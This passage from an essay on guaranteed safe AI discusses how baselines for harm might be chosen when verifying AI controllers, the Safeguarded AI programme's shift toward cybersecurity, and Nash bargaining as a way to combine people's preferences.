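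Their example of a self-driving car uses a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. The ranking makes no difference for the single infusion patient, because a higher level of welfare never fails a test that a lower level passes. With two patients, it can matter. Suppose both arrive with a welfare level of 0.6 and would fall to 0.3 if untreated. One plan brings them to 0.65 and 0.35, and another brings both to 0.45. Both plans pass the inaction test. If the threshold test comes next, the second plan ranks higher because neither patient falls below 0.4. If the starting-state test comes next, the first plan ranks higher because it keeps one patient at or above 0.6. Young describes a similar choice between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries.

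Using several baselines settles some cases without a value judgement. A controller that leaves the infusion patient below 0.3 fails all four tests, and one that achieves 0.7 or more passes them all. The choice of baseline matters only between those values. A verifier could report which baselines a plan satisfies, and people would have to resolve only the cases where the results differ. But those cases may be common, since they include all three options in the table.

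### Who makes the choice

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI largely accept that a verifier cannot determine the baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that choice to collective deliberation. They answer the sceptics' fourth premise by identifying who should make the value judgement, but they leave open how to make it.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, has worked on this question while changing direction. Dalrymple's 2024 plan gave the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed "if the AI did nothing". A controller that treats nobody would stay within that limit. Ammann's 2026 plan, which succeeded Dalrymple's, keeps the do-nothing comparison, but only as an example.

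Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, and early international agreement on its original approach had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and the deadline for its autumn round of applications is 31 October 2026.

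Cybersecurity is a good place to demonstrate formal verification, partly because many security properties can be specified without a general definition of harm. For the same reason, success there would provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify harm for a general-purpose assistant.

Ammann's programme has kept some work on the choice itself. It funds six teams, from fields including law, economics and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect society's values. Other teams are building tools to help people state their requirements and find hidden assumptions in a specification. Ammann is also interested in mathematical methods for combining the preferences of people who disagree, including when nobody knows those preferences fully.

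*A list of core AI safety problems* suggests one such method, Nash bargaining. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement, so it needs its own baseline. Suppose two hospitals are dividing one unit of a drug. If neither would get any without an agreement, the method gives each of them half. If one would get 0.4 anyway and the other nothing, it gives the first 0.7 and the second 0.3.

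Dalrymple proposes that if the talks fail, a randomly chosen participant should decide everything. A commenter objects that this would give enormous power to a few fanatics who want an AI system to torture heretics. Everyone else would face a small chance of a terrible outcome, and might accept very bad terms to avoid it.
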